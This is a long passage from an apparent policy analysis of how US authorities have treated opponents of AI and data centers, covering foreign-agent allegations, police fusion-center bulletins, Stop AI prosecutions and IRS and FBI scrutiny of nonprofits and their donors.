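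Lyman reports that six foreign-tied charities have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. This is his largest figure and the one least connected to China. He concentrates on the charities of Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and Alan Parker, who is British. The total covers many causes. The same report includes a narrower count, from the American Energy Institute, of $39 million in foreign donations to twelve groups that oppose data centers, about 2% of the larger sum. Cotton cited the $2 billion figure to Blanche but not the $39 million.

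Lyman also traces a 2024 grant of about $1.26 million from Wyss's foundation to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform, one of more than 230 groups that signed a December 2025 letter demanding a moratorium on data centers. He offers no evidence that Wyss asked for the signature. He finds it telling that Sanders's moratorium bill came 107 days after the letter, but it is common and legal for advocates and friendly legislators to work together that closely.

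Lyman concedes that whether the various foreign efforts are coordinated is a question for law enforcement. Yet he claims that public reporting already meets the legal threshold for applying FARA to Singham's network. Meeting it would require evidence of a request or of control, and shared offices are at most a reason to look for such evidence. But prosecutors might not need to prove that Beijing was involved. If Singham's permanent home is in Shanghai, FARA could treat him as a foreign principal despite his US citizenship, and the case would depend on whether his grantees campaigned at his request. Section 951 would still require a link to the Chinese government.

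The institute's second report, published in late June, is about the Party for Socialism and Liberation. According to the report's companion site, the party took part in 21 campaigns across 14 states and was a critical force in campaigns that delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion in projects. One project in DeForest, Wisconsin, accounts for $12 billion of that. Another $3.6 billion is for a project that moved to land outside Tucson after the city council voted 7–0 against it. In Monterey Park, California, where the party was one of six partners in a coalition, about 86% of voters approved a permanent ban. Margins this wide are hard to attribute to a small party, and even harder to attribute to China.

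OpenAI had more direct evidence, because it could see the operators' prompts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day of Cotton's letter, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned and that probably originated in China. Operators in one group, who likely worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips about data centers and power prices. The other group attacked US tariffs and technological dominance. Both groups used X accounts that were probably fake.

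OpenAI has an interest in the debate because it needs data centers and related accounts had made false claims about it, but it acknowledged that the operators had achieved little. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement, and the company put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence operation spreads. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also judged the campaigns ineffective. OpenAI did not identify any American group that took instructions from the operators. For one set of comics, the operators borrowed from a real regional newspaper's reporting on power prices, a grievance that already existed in the United States.

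The House members cited OpenAI's report anyway to support their concern that foreign-linked entities may be shaping the debate. They also cited a Fox News story about a "former Treasury advisor" and that person's views on the Singham network. Fox News' *Singham funding one of 'most subversive political networks' in America* identifies the adviser as Lyman, so this seemingly independent source is the author of the institute's reports.

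The lawmakers' concern is still serious. If a foreign government secretly directs an American campaign, outsiders may never see its instructions unless investigators can demand documents. China has also recruited Americans for this kind of work. Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty under Section 951 in May 2026. According to WilmerHale's summary, her plea agreement states that before she became mayor she helped run a news website and published material, both at the direction of Chinese officials. No comparable evidence has become public about a group that opposes data centers or frontier AI. The public evidence does show that China spreads messages against American data centers and that some of the groups opposing them have foreign donors.

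### The inquiry into Singham's network

On June 29, Fox News reported that a federal grand jury in Manhattan had issued subpoenas for financial records connected to Singham. Schaper reported in *American Socialists' Billionaire Sugar Daddy Is Under DOJ Investigation* that the Justice Department had confirmed the investigation to the Daily Wire. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, was leading it with Blanche's authorization. By mid-July, CBS News was reporting an inquiry under both tax law and foreign-agent law in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*.

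News of the subpoenas came nineteen days after Cotton's letter, but officials were interested in Singham long before they connected him with AI. ICNL, a group that tracks laws on nonprofits, summarizes one demand for Code Pink's communications with him in *Letter to Code Pink regarding potential FARA violation*. The demand concerned Code Pink's stance on China. In September 2025 Representative Anna Paulina Luna predicted that the department would charge Singham under FARA. That year a homeland security official also told the journalist Ken Klippenstein that the government was scrutinizing Singham under NSPM-7, the presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and organized political violence.

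Members of Congress have had other complaints about the network. Senator Rick Scott cited a trip to Cuba when he asked the IRS to end Code Pink's tax exemption, according to his office's *Sen. Rick Scott Sends Letter to IRS CEO*. A grand jury subpoena is an official act that imposes real burdens, so the inquiry meets the first two tests for disfavour, but there is little sign that opposition to AI prompted it.

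Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, has pursued the same network over its tax status. His committee sent inquiries to three groups with Singham funding. In April 2026, he and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the IRS to examine the network's tax-exempt organizations. In the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith* (2026), issued the day after the Fox report, Smith presented the grand jury inquiry as aligned with his own. When Lyman published his first report in May, none of the groups had lost its exemption. Smith will lose control of the review when Democrats take over the House in January.

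The grand jury inquiry doesn't depend on Congress, but the officials around it have changed. By mid-September, Jamie McDonald held Clayton's post in Manhattan and Blanche had become attorney general, according to the US Department of Justice's *Members Of Russian Intelligence Services Network Charged With Conspiring To Finance Terrorism* (2026). No charges against Singham were public by November.

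### The Justice Department's September notice

On September 16, the Justice Department issued a press release to "remind the public" of FARA and Section 951. In the passages that journalists and law firms quoted, the department warns of foreign governments that use undisclosed agents or covert funding to influence public debate, "suborn sedition" or interfere with official proceedings. Those passages don't mention AI or data centers.

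The Ritz Herald quotes department officials as promising not to inhibit anyone's constitutionally protected speech and saying that political associations, activities or beliefs would not "illegitimately" influence their decisions. The word "illegitimately" implies that beliefs might sometimes influence a decision legitimately.

Critics worried most about a passage on demonstrations. According to The Ritz Herald, anyone acting as an agent of a foreign power may have to register or notify the government of public activity, including demonstrations meant to advance that power's propaganda or other goals. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, wrote that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public must notify the government, leaving out the condition that the person be an agent. This omission makes the department appear to be threatening ordinary protesters,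 when the notice largely restates existing law.

Klippenstein's suspicion about the timing is more reasonable. Two days before the notice, Trump had described the opposition to AI as a conspiracy that pleased only China, and three days after it he wrote of using the criminal and civil justice system against "BAD" actors. Klippenstein acknowledged that the department hadn't identified any particular protests, though he thought it was easy to guess which ones it meant. But the department had announced charges against members of a Russian intelligence network the day before the notice, and it had been working on its FARA rules since at least August, so AI was not the only possible reason for the notice. Unless a record of the department's reasons emerges, the link to Trump's posts remains a plausible inference.

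Law firms told their clients to take the notice seriously whatever its origin. WilmerHale thought enforcement might be expanding despite Bondi's policy, especially where foreign governments are involved. The other firm writing on Mondaq also thought enforcement might increase, after a year of relatively few cases.

The Justice Department may soon change its FARA regulations. The Biden administration proposed revisions in January 2025, and in August 2026 the department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of them. It expects to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use and to clarify how agents must label digital media, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). If charities get no similar relief, a company that lobbies for data centers on behalf of a foreign parent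 could find it easier to avoid registration than a nonprofit that opposes them at a foreign donor's request. WilmerHale cautions that it is too soon to tell how far the exemptions will expand, because the department has not published the final text.

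## Police monitoring of protest and criticism

Since at least December 2025, American police intelligence offices have circulated warnings about violence by opponents of AI and data centers. At least one office treated lawful protest as a sign of danger. The published parts of these warnings mostly concern data-center opponents and name no AI safety group. The AI-risk activists who have faced criminal charges belong to Stop AI, whose members blocked office doors.

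### How a post reaches a patrol officer

A fusion center is an office where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The United States set up a network of these centers after the September 11, 2001 attacks and now has 80, according to WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (2026).

In a hypothetical case, a woman photographs the site of a planned data center for a leaflet, and a security guard calls the police. She has broken no law, but an officer files a suspicious-activity report, a short record of behavior that might come before a crime. At the fusion center, an analyst compares the report with others and with angry posts on social media. If the analyst sees a pattern, he sends other agencies a bulletin describing it. A sergeant then tells patrol officers to watch the site, and one of them stops the next person with a camera. That officer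 may never have seen the original report or know how little it contained.

Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) reports that the Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center lists "photography" and "observation" of data centers as suspicious activity. Such behavior can precede an attack, but journalists and neighbors also photograph and observe data centers. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that suspicious-activity reports are "incredibly unreliable" and that officers can read their own biases into them.

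### What NSPM-7 orders

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on September 25, 2025, shortly after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The text, The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), blames recent political violence on organized campaigns and orders several agencies to pursue the people and money behind them:

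- Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring the FBI together with other agencies, must investigate people who recruit or radicalize others for political violence. They must also investigate the funders and staff of organizations that sponsor or aid such crimes, and foreign-linked nonprofits that violate FARA or launder money by funding groups that "support or encourage domestic terrorism".
- The Justice Department must prosecute the related federal crimes as fully as the law permits. It must also tell investigators which behaviors and motives are common among the groups responsible, and it may recommend that the president designate a group a domestic terrorist organization.
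- The Treasury must trace the money, and the IRS must make sure that no tax-exempt organization finances political violence, even indirectly.
- Federal officers must question people engaged in "political violence or lawlessness" about who organized and paid for it before any plea deal.

The memorandum orders investigations into crimes and names anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist beliefs as common threads "animating this violent conduct". It never mentions AI or data centers. WIRED describes it more broadly, as an instruction to target anyone with those beliefs.

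Even so, it gives officials wide discretion. Its list of politically motivated terrorist acts includes trespass and civil disorder alongside assault and arson-like destruction of property. A group that denounces AI companies in anti-capitalist terms and then holds a sit-in would match both a listed motive and a listed act without hurting anyone. The instruction to look for shared motives also encourages investigators to start with people's beliefs.

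Some local police have followed the president's lead. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a month after Trump's separate order against antifa, a bulletin from a Miami-Dade fusion center described the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning legal group, as antifa's "legal representative". The bulletin also treated inflatable animal costumes as antifa propaganda. A White House spokesperson replied that the memorandum targets people engaged in organized political violence. *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* (Patel, 2026) argues that a presidential order has turned the post-2001 system of police cooperation against the administration's political opponents.

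The Miami-Dade bulletin shows that Washington's language can reach a local fusion center within weeks. But the bulletin was about antifa, and fusion centers were already suspicious of protest before NSPM-7, having warned about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologized because the state had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included anti-fracking activists.

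### What the leaked documents flag

The most detailed evidence of police monitoring of AI critics is a confidential bulletin by analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) made the bulletin public on June 1. It lists no individual author and appears to date from December 4, 2025, ten weeks after NSPM-7. About three of its 13 pages are about data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could*. The newspaper could not independently verify the bulletin, but a police spokesman did not dispute it.

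The analysts judged that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" data centers. Their evidence included jokes, anger and a few posts that deserved a closer look. An anarchist blog had called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* science fiction series, beside a cartoon of a computer pierced by arrows. A Facebook meme joked about a moral duty to sabotage data centers. The analysts wrote that commenters under it had discussed a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target", although The Intercept found copies of the meme elsewhere that were unrelated to any particular site. The analysts also drew on a Homeland Security report about an online forum where users discussed attacking data centers with magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse.

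They acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers near Philadelphia and gave their assessment only "medium confidence". They still listed signs that the threat was growing, including small acts of vandalism, boycott calls, "more disruptive First Amendment activity" and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Investigating a post that mentions explosives and a named site is ordinary police work, but a complaint about an electricity bill is not evidence that the customer will attack anything. Treating such complaints as an indicator makes a popular political opinion a reason for police attention.

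The center did not respond to The Intercept. Sergeant Eric Gripp, the police spokesman, told the Inquirer that officers routinely analyze public information about many possible threats and do not mean to "characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". He declined to discuss the bulletin or say whether the monitoring continued. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, saw an effort to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all".

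WIRED's documents cover more of the country, but less of their content is public. In May 2026, the magazine reported on more than 1,000 unpublished pages from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, and concluded that police were now watching a broad new category of "anti-tech" extremists. The page count doesn't show how much of the material is about AI. Even the Philadelphia bulletin was mostly about other things.

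In the most sweeping passage that WIRED quoted, analysts at New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that AI might within five years fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public FBI or Homeland Security guide. In Western Pennsylvania, analysts warned that foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists "may target U.S. data centers", according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. A Virginia bulletin raised the possibility that anti-government extremists who believe conspiracy theories would scout technology sites. The passages that WIRED and others quoted describe possible threats but no specific plot.

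Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that the FBI told WIRED it investigates people who commit or intend violence and other federal crimes or who threaten national security, and that the FBI would say nothing more. That is a reasonable description of the FBI's job, but it does not explain why bulletins list lawful behavior.

The New York report also comes closest to discussing AI safety groups. Its analysts feared that "paranoid views regarding AI" would spread after the trial of the Zizians, a small group that authorities have linked to several killings. They described the Zizians as believing that a godlike AI is imminent and that people must devote themselves to making it conform to human morality. WIRED points out that many alignment researchers and even AI companies share a milder version of this belief. An officer who had read only the New York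 report might therefore mistake an ordinary talk about AI risk for a sign of extremism. No published excerpt shows that this has happened, or that police have opened a file on an outside evaluator or a policy institute.

It is also unclear how much harm the bulletins have done. The Philadelphia bulletin is a state act, and the list of indicators depends partly on people's opinions. But being mentioned in a bulletin isn't the same as losing a job or being arrested, and no one has publicly traced any stop or arrest to the documents. Police can do more than read public posts, however. According to WIRED, New York police and the FBI monitored a private Signal chat of volunteers who observed immigration court hearings. A similar operation against AI critics would be much more intrusive, but none is on record.

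### The violence behind the warnings

The case for monitoring became stronger in April 2026. Early that month, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Prosecutors allege that a few days later, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. He then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters, according to federal charges reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). No one was hurt.

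*After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that gunfire also hit Altman's home within three days of the firebomb, but that authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI. Published accounts of Moreno-Gama's case give the charges but no verdict.

Local officials have also reported threats over data centers. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) places the American attacks in a longer history. Lubrano, a political scientist who studies anti-technology extremism, defines it as a set of beliefs whose final goal is to eradicate technology. His examples include a group that burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands without electricity, suspected anarchist sabotage near Bourges in France, and an arrest in Rome over an alleged plot inspired by the Unabomber. He believes this violence has been rising quietly for years, though he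 acknowledges that nobody has built a comprehensive database of attacks. Without one, it is hard to know whether attacks have increased or are just getting more attention.

The Zizians, a group obsessed with AI as a threat to human existence, are a weaker example of anti-AI violence than they seem. Prosecutors have charged three members with murder, but the dead include a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, neither of whom was involved in building AI. The killings show that a few people who feared AI were dangerous, but not that this fear was the motive.

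Some researchers expect more violence. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the counterterrorism center at West Point, argues that AI, partly by disrupting labor markets, is creating social conditions that have historically preceded political violence. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* criticizes the debate for focusing on how extremists use AI and neglecting AI as their target. If the authorities had ignored a public threat against a councilor who was later shot, they would rightly be blamed.

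The Philadelphia analysts were arguably partly right, since they had warned of attacks four months before April. But they had predicted attacks on data centers, and the American attackers in April targeted people's homes and a company's offices.

Some in Silicon Valley blamed AI critics for inspiring the attack on Altman. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* argues more carefully that fear of the end of the world can drive people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. That may be a good reason for campaigners to choose their words carefully, but it doesn't make their lawful speech evidence of a crime. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of public concern rather than extremism. Lubrano, who takes the threat more seriously than most, warns that treating lawful critics as a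 security problem could deepen grievances and help extremists recruit.

### Why a broad indicator flags mostly harmless people

An indicator that flags nearly every attacker can still be almost useless for finding one, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 100,000 people criticize AI or data centers and 10 of them are planning violence. Suppose also that an indicator, such as angry posts about data centers, flags 90% of those 10 and 20% of everyone else. It would flag 9 people who are planning violence and 19,998 who are not, so only about one in 2,200 of the people flagged would be planning violence.

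An analyst would need about ten years to review the list at one hour per name, and the list would not include one planner.

A narrower indicator does much better. Suppose analysts flag only posts that threaten a named person or place, and that this catches half of the planners and one in a thousand of the rest:

| | Angry posts about data centers | Threats against a named target |
|---|---|---|
| Planners flagged | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
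| Other people flagged | 19,998 | About 100 |
| Share of flagged people who plan violence | About 1 in 2,200 | About 1 in 21 |

The narrow indicator misses four more planners, which is serious if one of them kills someone. But police can realistically check 105 people, not 20,000.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be worse for the police. In a Gallup poll cited by The Intercept, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center near them, so "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" could apply to far more than a fifth of a town's residents.

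Moreno-Gama's history also supports the narrower approach. Lubrano writes that months before the attack, Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" CEOs in a podcast interview, a reference to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive. That remark was a better warning sign than his opposition to AI, which he shared with millions of people who have never attacked anyone.

The arithmetic matters less for a bulletin that only calls for more frequent patrols past a building. A patrol can protect a site without a list of suspects, and it places little burden on critics. Problems arise when officers use the same indicators to choose people to question or follow.

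The number of reports may grow if the government designates AI as critical infrastructure, the category that covers dams and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have lobbied for this designation for months, and that it would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. His unnamed sources think its main use would be surveillance of critics. Recent outages in banking and aviation give supporters a more ordinary reason to want better protection.

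One of those supporters is Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy institute that helped lead the July letter about the Hugging Face breach. In August it called for the designation because so many other critical sectors now depend on AI. Even if the group sincerely wants stronger security for AI systems, its support could help expand a system that monitors its allies.

### Arrests at blockades and public meetings

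On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI employees called 911. Police told the protesters they were on private property and could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused to move, so officers cut the chain and cited them, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*.

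One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial in 2026 on four misdemeanor counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. She argued that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her about the risks of advanced AI. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that the jury rejected that defence and convicted her on every count. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns.

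The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, beginning August 14. It also imposed fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's offices, an order her lawyer planned to challenge. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, police have arrested several Stop AI members at blockades and other protests since 2024, but she was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. Supporters call her the first person jailed over an AI protest. Russell said that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished".

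The record suggests that she was punished for her conduct rather than her message. The police offered her a place to continue the protest with the same message. The charges concerned the blocked door and her refusal to leave. After the verdict, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that protesters may not "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

San Francisco also prosecuted people who blocked traffic for another cause. On July 2, 2026, a jury convicted seven pro-Palestinian protesters who had shut down the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024. ABC7 San Francisco's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters found guilty on lesser charges* (2026) reports that all seven were found guilty of false imprisonment. The judge declared a mistrial on the felony charges, according to David's *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail* (2026).

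The heavier charges for closing the bridge make it hard to argue that the city prosecutes only critics of AI. They don't prove that prosecutors went easy on Stop AI, because a closed bridge traps far more people than a locked office door. A closer comparison would be a group with a different cause that chained a company's door, refused to move and received only a warning. Without such a case, Kaufmyn's conviction looks like ordinary enforcement, and the stay-away order seems to be a response to where she committed the offence.

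Arrests of data-center opponents at public meetings are harder to judge. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes both threats against local officials and arrests of residents. An official who has received threats has good reason to want police in the room. But Tom's Hardware mentions one person who was arrested after speaking a few seconds over the time limit. A time limit is formally neutral, so whether it was applied fairly depends on whether the same officials let the developer's supporters exceed it.

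## Tax status, grants and donors

Most groups that work on AI risk rely on gifts from a few wealthy donors and seem to get little government money. Tax law therefore gives the US government more leverage over them than grants do. Since 2025, federal investigators have pursued left-leaning nonprofits under tax and fraud law, but no AI safety group is among the publicly named targets.

### Who pays for the work

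Coefficient Giving, long the largest funder, gave about $1 billion in 2025, according to a forum copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, but that total includes causes other than AI safety. Other funders are growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and a running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's money, planned $20–40 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about 86% of that fund's 2025 grants to AI.

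These figures can't be used to work out each donor's share reliably. Manifund warns in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that many of its numbers are best guesses, and that some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Dependence on a donor is easier to see in individual groups. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of the two outside bodies that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

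Government's share of funding is even less certain, but the examples suggest that it is small for independent groups. METR is funded by donations. FAR.AI, a research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, none of them a federal agency: three philanthropies, a Georgetown University research center and a fund backed by the frontier companies' industry body. University researchers depend more on public money.

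Private money may soon matter even more. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan points out the awkward result that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

An official who wanted to weaken these groups would gain little by cutting their grants, but investigating one large donor would unsettle many organizations at once, including some that had never attracted the government's attention.

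### How a charity can lose its exemption

Many nonprofits that do research or advocacy are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They pay no income tax on donations, and American donors can deduct their gifts. In return, a charity must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of what it does. Because that test is vague, a charity can choose a spending formula under section 501(h) instead. Under the formula, a charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission may use $250,000 of it for lobbying, including up to $62,500 for urging the public to contact legislators. The ceiling is $1 million a year. A report on the dangers of AI usually doesn't count as lobbying, but an advertisement asking readers to call their senator about a bill does.

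A campaign that wants to lobby more can organize under section 501(c)(4), which is for social welfare groups. It may then lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. A charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status can also keep speaking and lobbying, but many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts from which people give to charity over time) would stop funding it.

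Charities must also avoid serving private interests. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying Restrictions*, its Republican chairman, James Comer, demands records from the State Democracy Defenders Fund, which opposes many of Trump's policies. He suspects that the fund took positions on corporate matters, including a media merger, to please donors. His inquiry isn't about AI, but the same theory could be used against a charity whose donors own part of an AI company and would profit from rules that burden that company's rivals. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, both invested early in Anthropic.

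An examination can begin with a charity's annual filing, a complaint or a referral from another agency. IRS procedures require impartial selection and an independent review of which files to examine, as two Democratic senators noted in a September letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Criminal investigators have a separate rule against opening a case because of political affiliation, though an informant who gives them a lead may have political motives. Investigators' leads come from other IRS divisions, other agencies, informants and whistleblowers, as the IRS's recently retired National Fraud Counsel explains in Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*.

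If a civil examination goes badly, it usually proceeds as follows:

1. An agent asks for records and interviews staff, then proposes revocation in writing.
2. The charity has 30 days to protest to the IRS's independent appeals office.
3. If it loses there, the IRS issues a final letter, and the charity has 90 days to ask the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington to overturn it.

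No deadline applies to the examination itself, so a contested case can take years.

Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, the Treasury secretary or White House staff to ask the IRS, even indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer. The penalty is up to five years in prison, and IRS employees who receive such a request must report it, according to an April 2026 letter from Rep. Doggett's office. The ban doesn't cover the attorney general or members of Congress, who can lawfully refer a taxpayer to the IRS.

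### What an examination costs without revocation

A charity keeps its tax exemption while the IRS examines it, but the work of responding starts at once. The former fraud counsel advises nonprofits to prepare a log of bank statements, board minutes, grant agreements, employee files and contractor arrangements before any investigator contacts them, and warns that civil and criminal investigators may work in parallel, so an answer given to an auditor could matter to a prosecutor. A large university has lawyers for this work, but in a policy institute with six employees, the director would probably do much of it instead of meeting legislators.

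Donors may react before the IRS has found any violation. Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'* reports that the reviews the Treasury is discussing could lead to large back payments and penalties. A foundation choosing between two similar institutes has a reason to prefer the one without that risk, and it doesn't have to explain its decision to the other.

Even a rumor about tax status can disrupt civil society groups. *The Weaponization of the Government Against Civil Society* (American Oversight, 2025) describes the upheaval after climate groups heard in April 2025 that Trump would sign an order removing their tax exemptions. That month Trump also said that his administration was "looking at" Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, and called tax exemption "a privilege". Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the nonprofit Protect Democracy, told House Democrats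 that uncertainty about who is under investigation makes the threat more intimidating. In *Prepared Statement of Rachel Goodman* (2026), she also objects to a rule that, by her account, would let the administration deny student-loan forgiveness to employees of nonprofits it disagrees with. Such a rule could make hiring harder even for groups that are never audited.

### The FBI and IRS operation

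In March 2026, CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links* reported that the two agencies had a joint command center to investigate nonprofits. The center grew out of National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) and a December 2025 memo in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told investigators to consider tax crimes by extremist groups. The FBI hosts the center, and IRS criminal investigators join it for a year at a time. The IRS confirmed that it was helping to investigate people and entities that "may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence".

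The government could point to real violence, as a Texas jury that same month convicted nine people over an attack on an immigration detention center, on charges that included attempted murder. If someone had paid for the weapons, investigators would have had to trace the funding. But Bondi's description of the suspects is a problem because it includes anti-capitalism and opposition to immigration enforcement. Tom Brzozowski, the Justice Department's former counsel on domestic terrorism, told CBS News that agents may read public material freely but need a factual basis to keep it in an investigative file.

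The IRS contingent is small compared with the agency's criminal unit, which has roughly 3,000 people. IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told senators in April that 15 employees were working on the effort, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026). Records in Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* list 13, including 10 agents.

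In November the New York Times obtained part of an internal memo on the work of IRS investigators from March through July. They had opened at least four criminal investigations, referred at least four tax-exempt groups for civil audits and joined nine grand juries. They also reviewed subpoenaed Venmo records of people arrested at protests outside an immigration detention center in Newark, and of businesses they thought might be paying for the protests. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes the Times calling the investigations "the clearest sign yet" that Trump had drawn the IRS into enforcing his political agenda.

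Nobody outside the government knows whether that is right, because the names of the targets are missing. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don’t Know*, the Times saw six of the memo's eight pages, and the names were apparently on the other two. FIRE, a free-speech group, concedes in its critique, *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech*, that some cases may involve actual crimes. An AI group could in theory be among the targets, but the known work concerned antifa, immigration protests and several attacks or alleged plots, and no published part of it mentions AI.

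Officials also discussed a faster audit process that would revoke the tax exemption of any organization whose leaders were under indictment. Prosecutors could then end a charity's exemption without winning a conviction. IRS lawyers doubted that the process was legally sound, and Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump’s IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026) reports that the agency has not adopted it.

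### The reported lists

In October 2025, before the joint operation, the Wall Street Journal reported that a senior IRS official had compiled a list of possible targets, including the financier George Soros and organizations connected to him. Protect Democracy asked several agencies for any such lists under the Freedom of Information Act. When the agencies missed the legal deadlines, it sued the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security and the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau on November 24. Protect Democracy (2025) argued in its announcement that the public should know whether the government was investigating nonprofits because the president disagrees with them. The group is seeking records, not a court order to stop any investigation.

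A second report appeared in the right-leaning New York Post in August 2026. Citing unnamed sources, it described a "blueprint" by associates of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for revoking the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, with much of the work to be finished before the midterm elections. The report named Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and also referred to "anti-corporate" and labor-aligned organizations without naming them.

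Bisignano has denied political influence, telling the Senate that the IRS has "never" acted on Trump's statements about his opponents. As of September, Talking Points Memo knew of no attempt to revoke a charity's status for political reasons. Republicans also have a grievance, because the IRS gave extra scrutiny to conservative groups' applications in the years before 2013. That history is a good argument for choosing which groups to examine without regard to their party ties.

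No AI group appears among the published names. The closest category is "anti-corporate", which would fit an antitrust group that attacks technology companies better than an evaluator like METR, which works with them. Soros's place on both lists is also relevant, because many progressive groups rely on his money just as many AI safety groups rely on Moskovitz's.

### The Southern Poverty Law Center case

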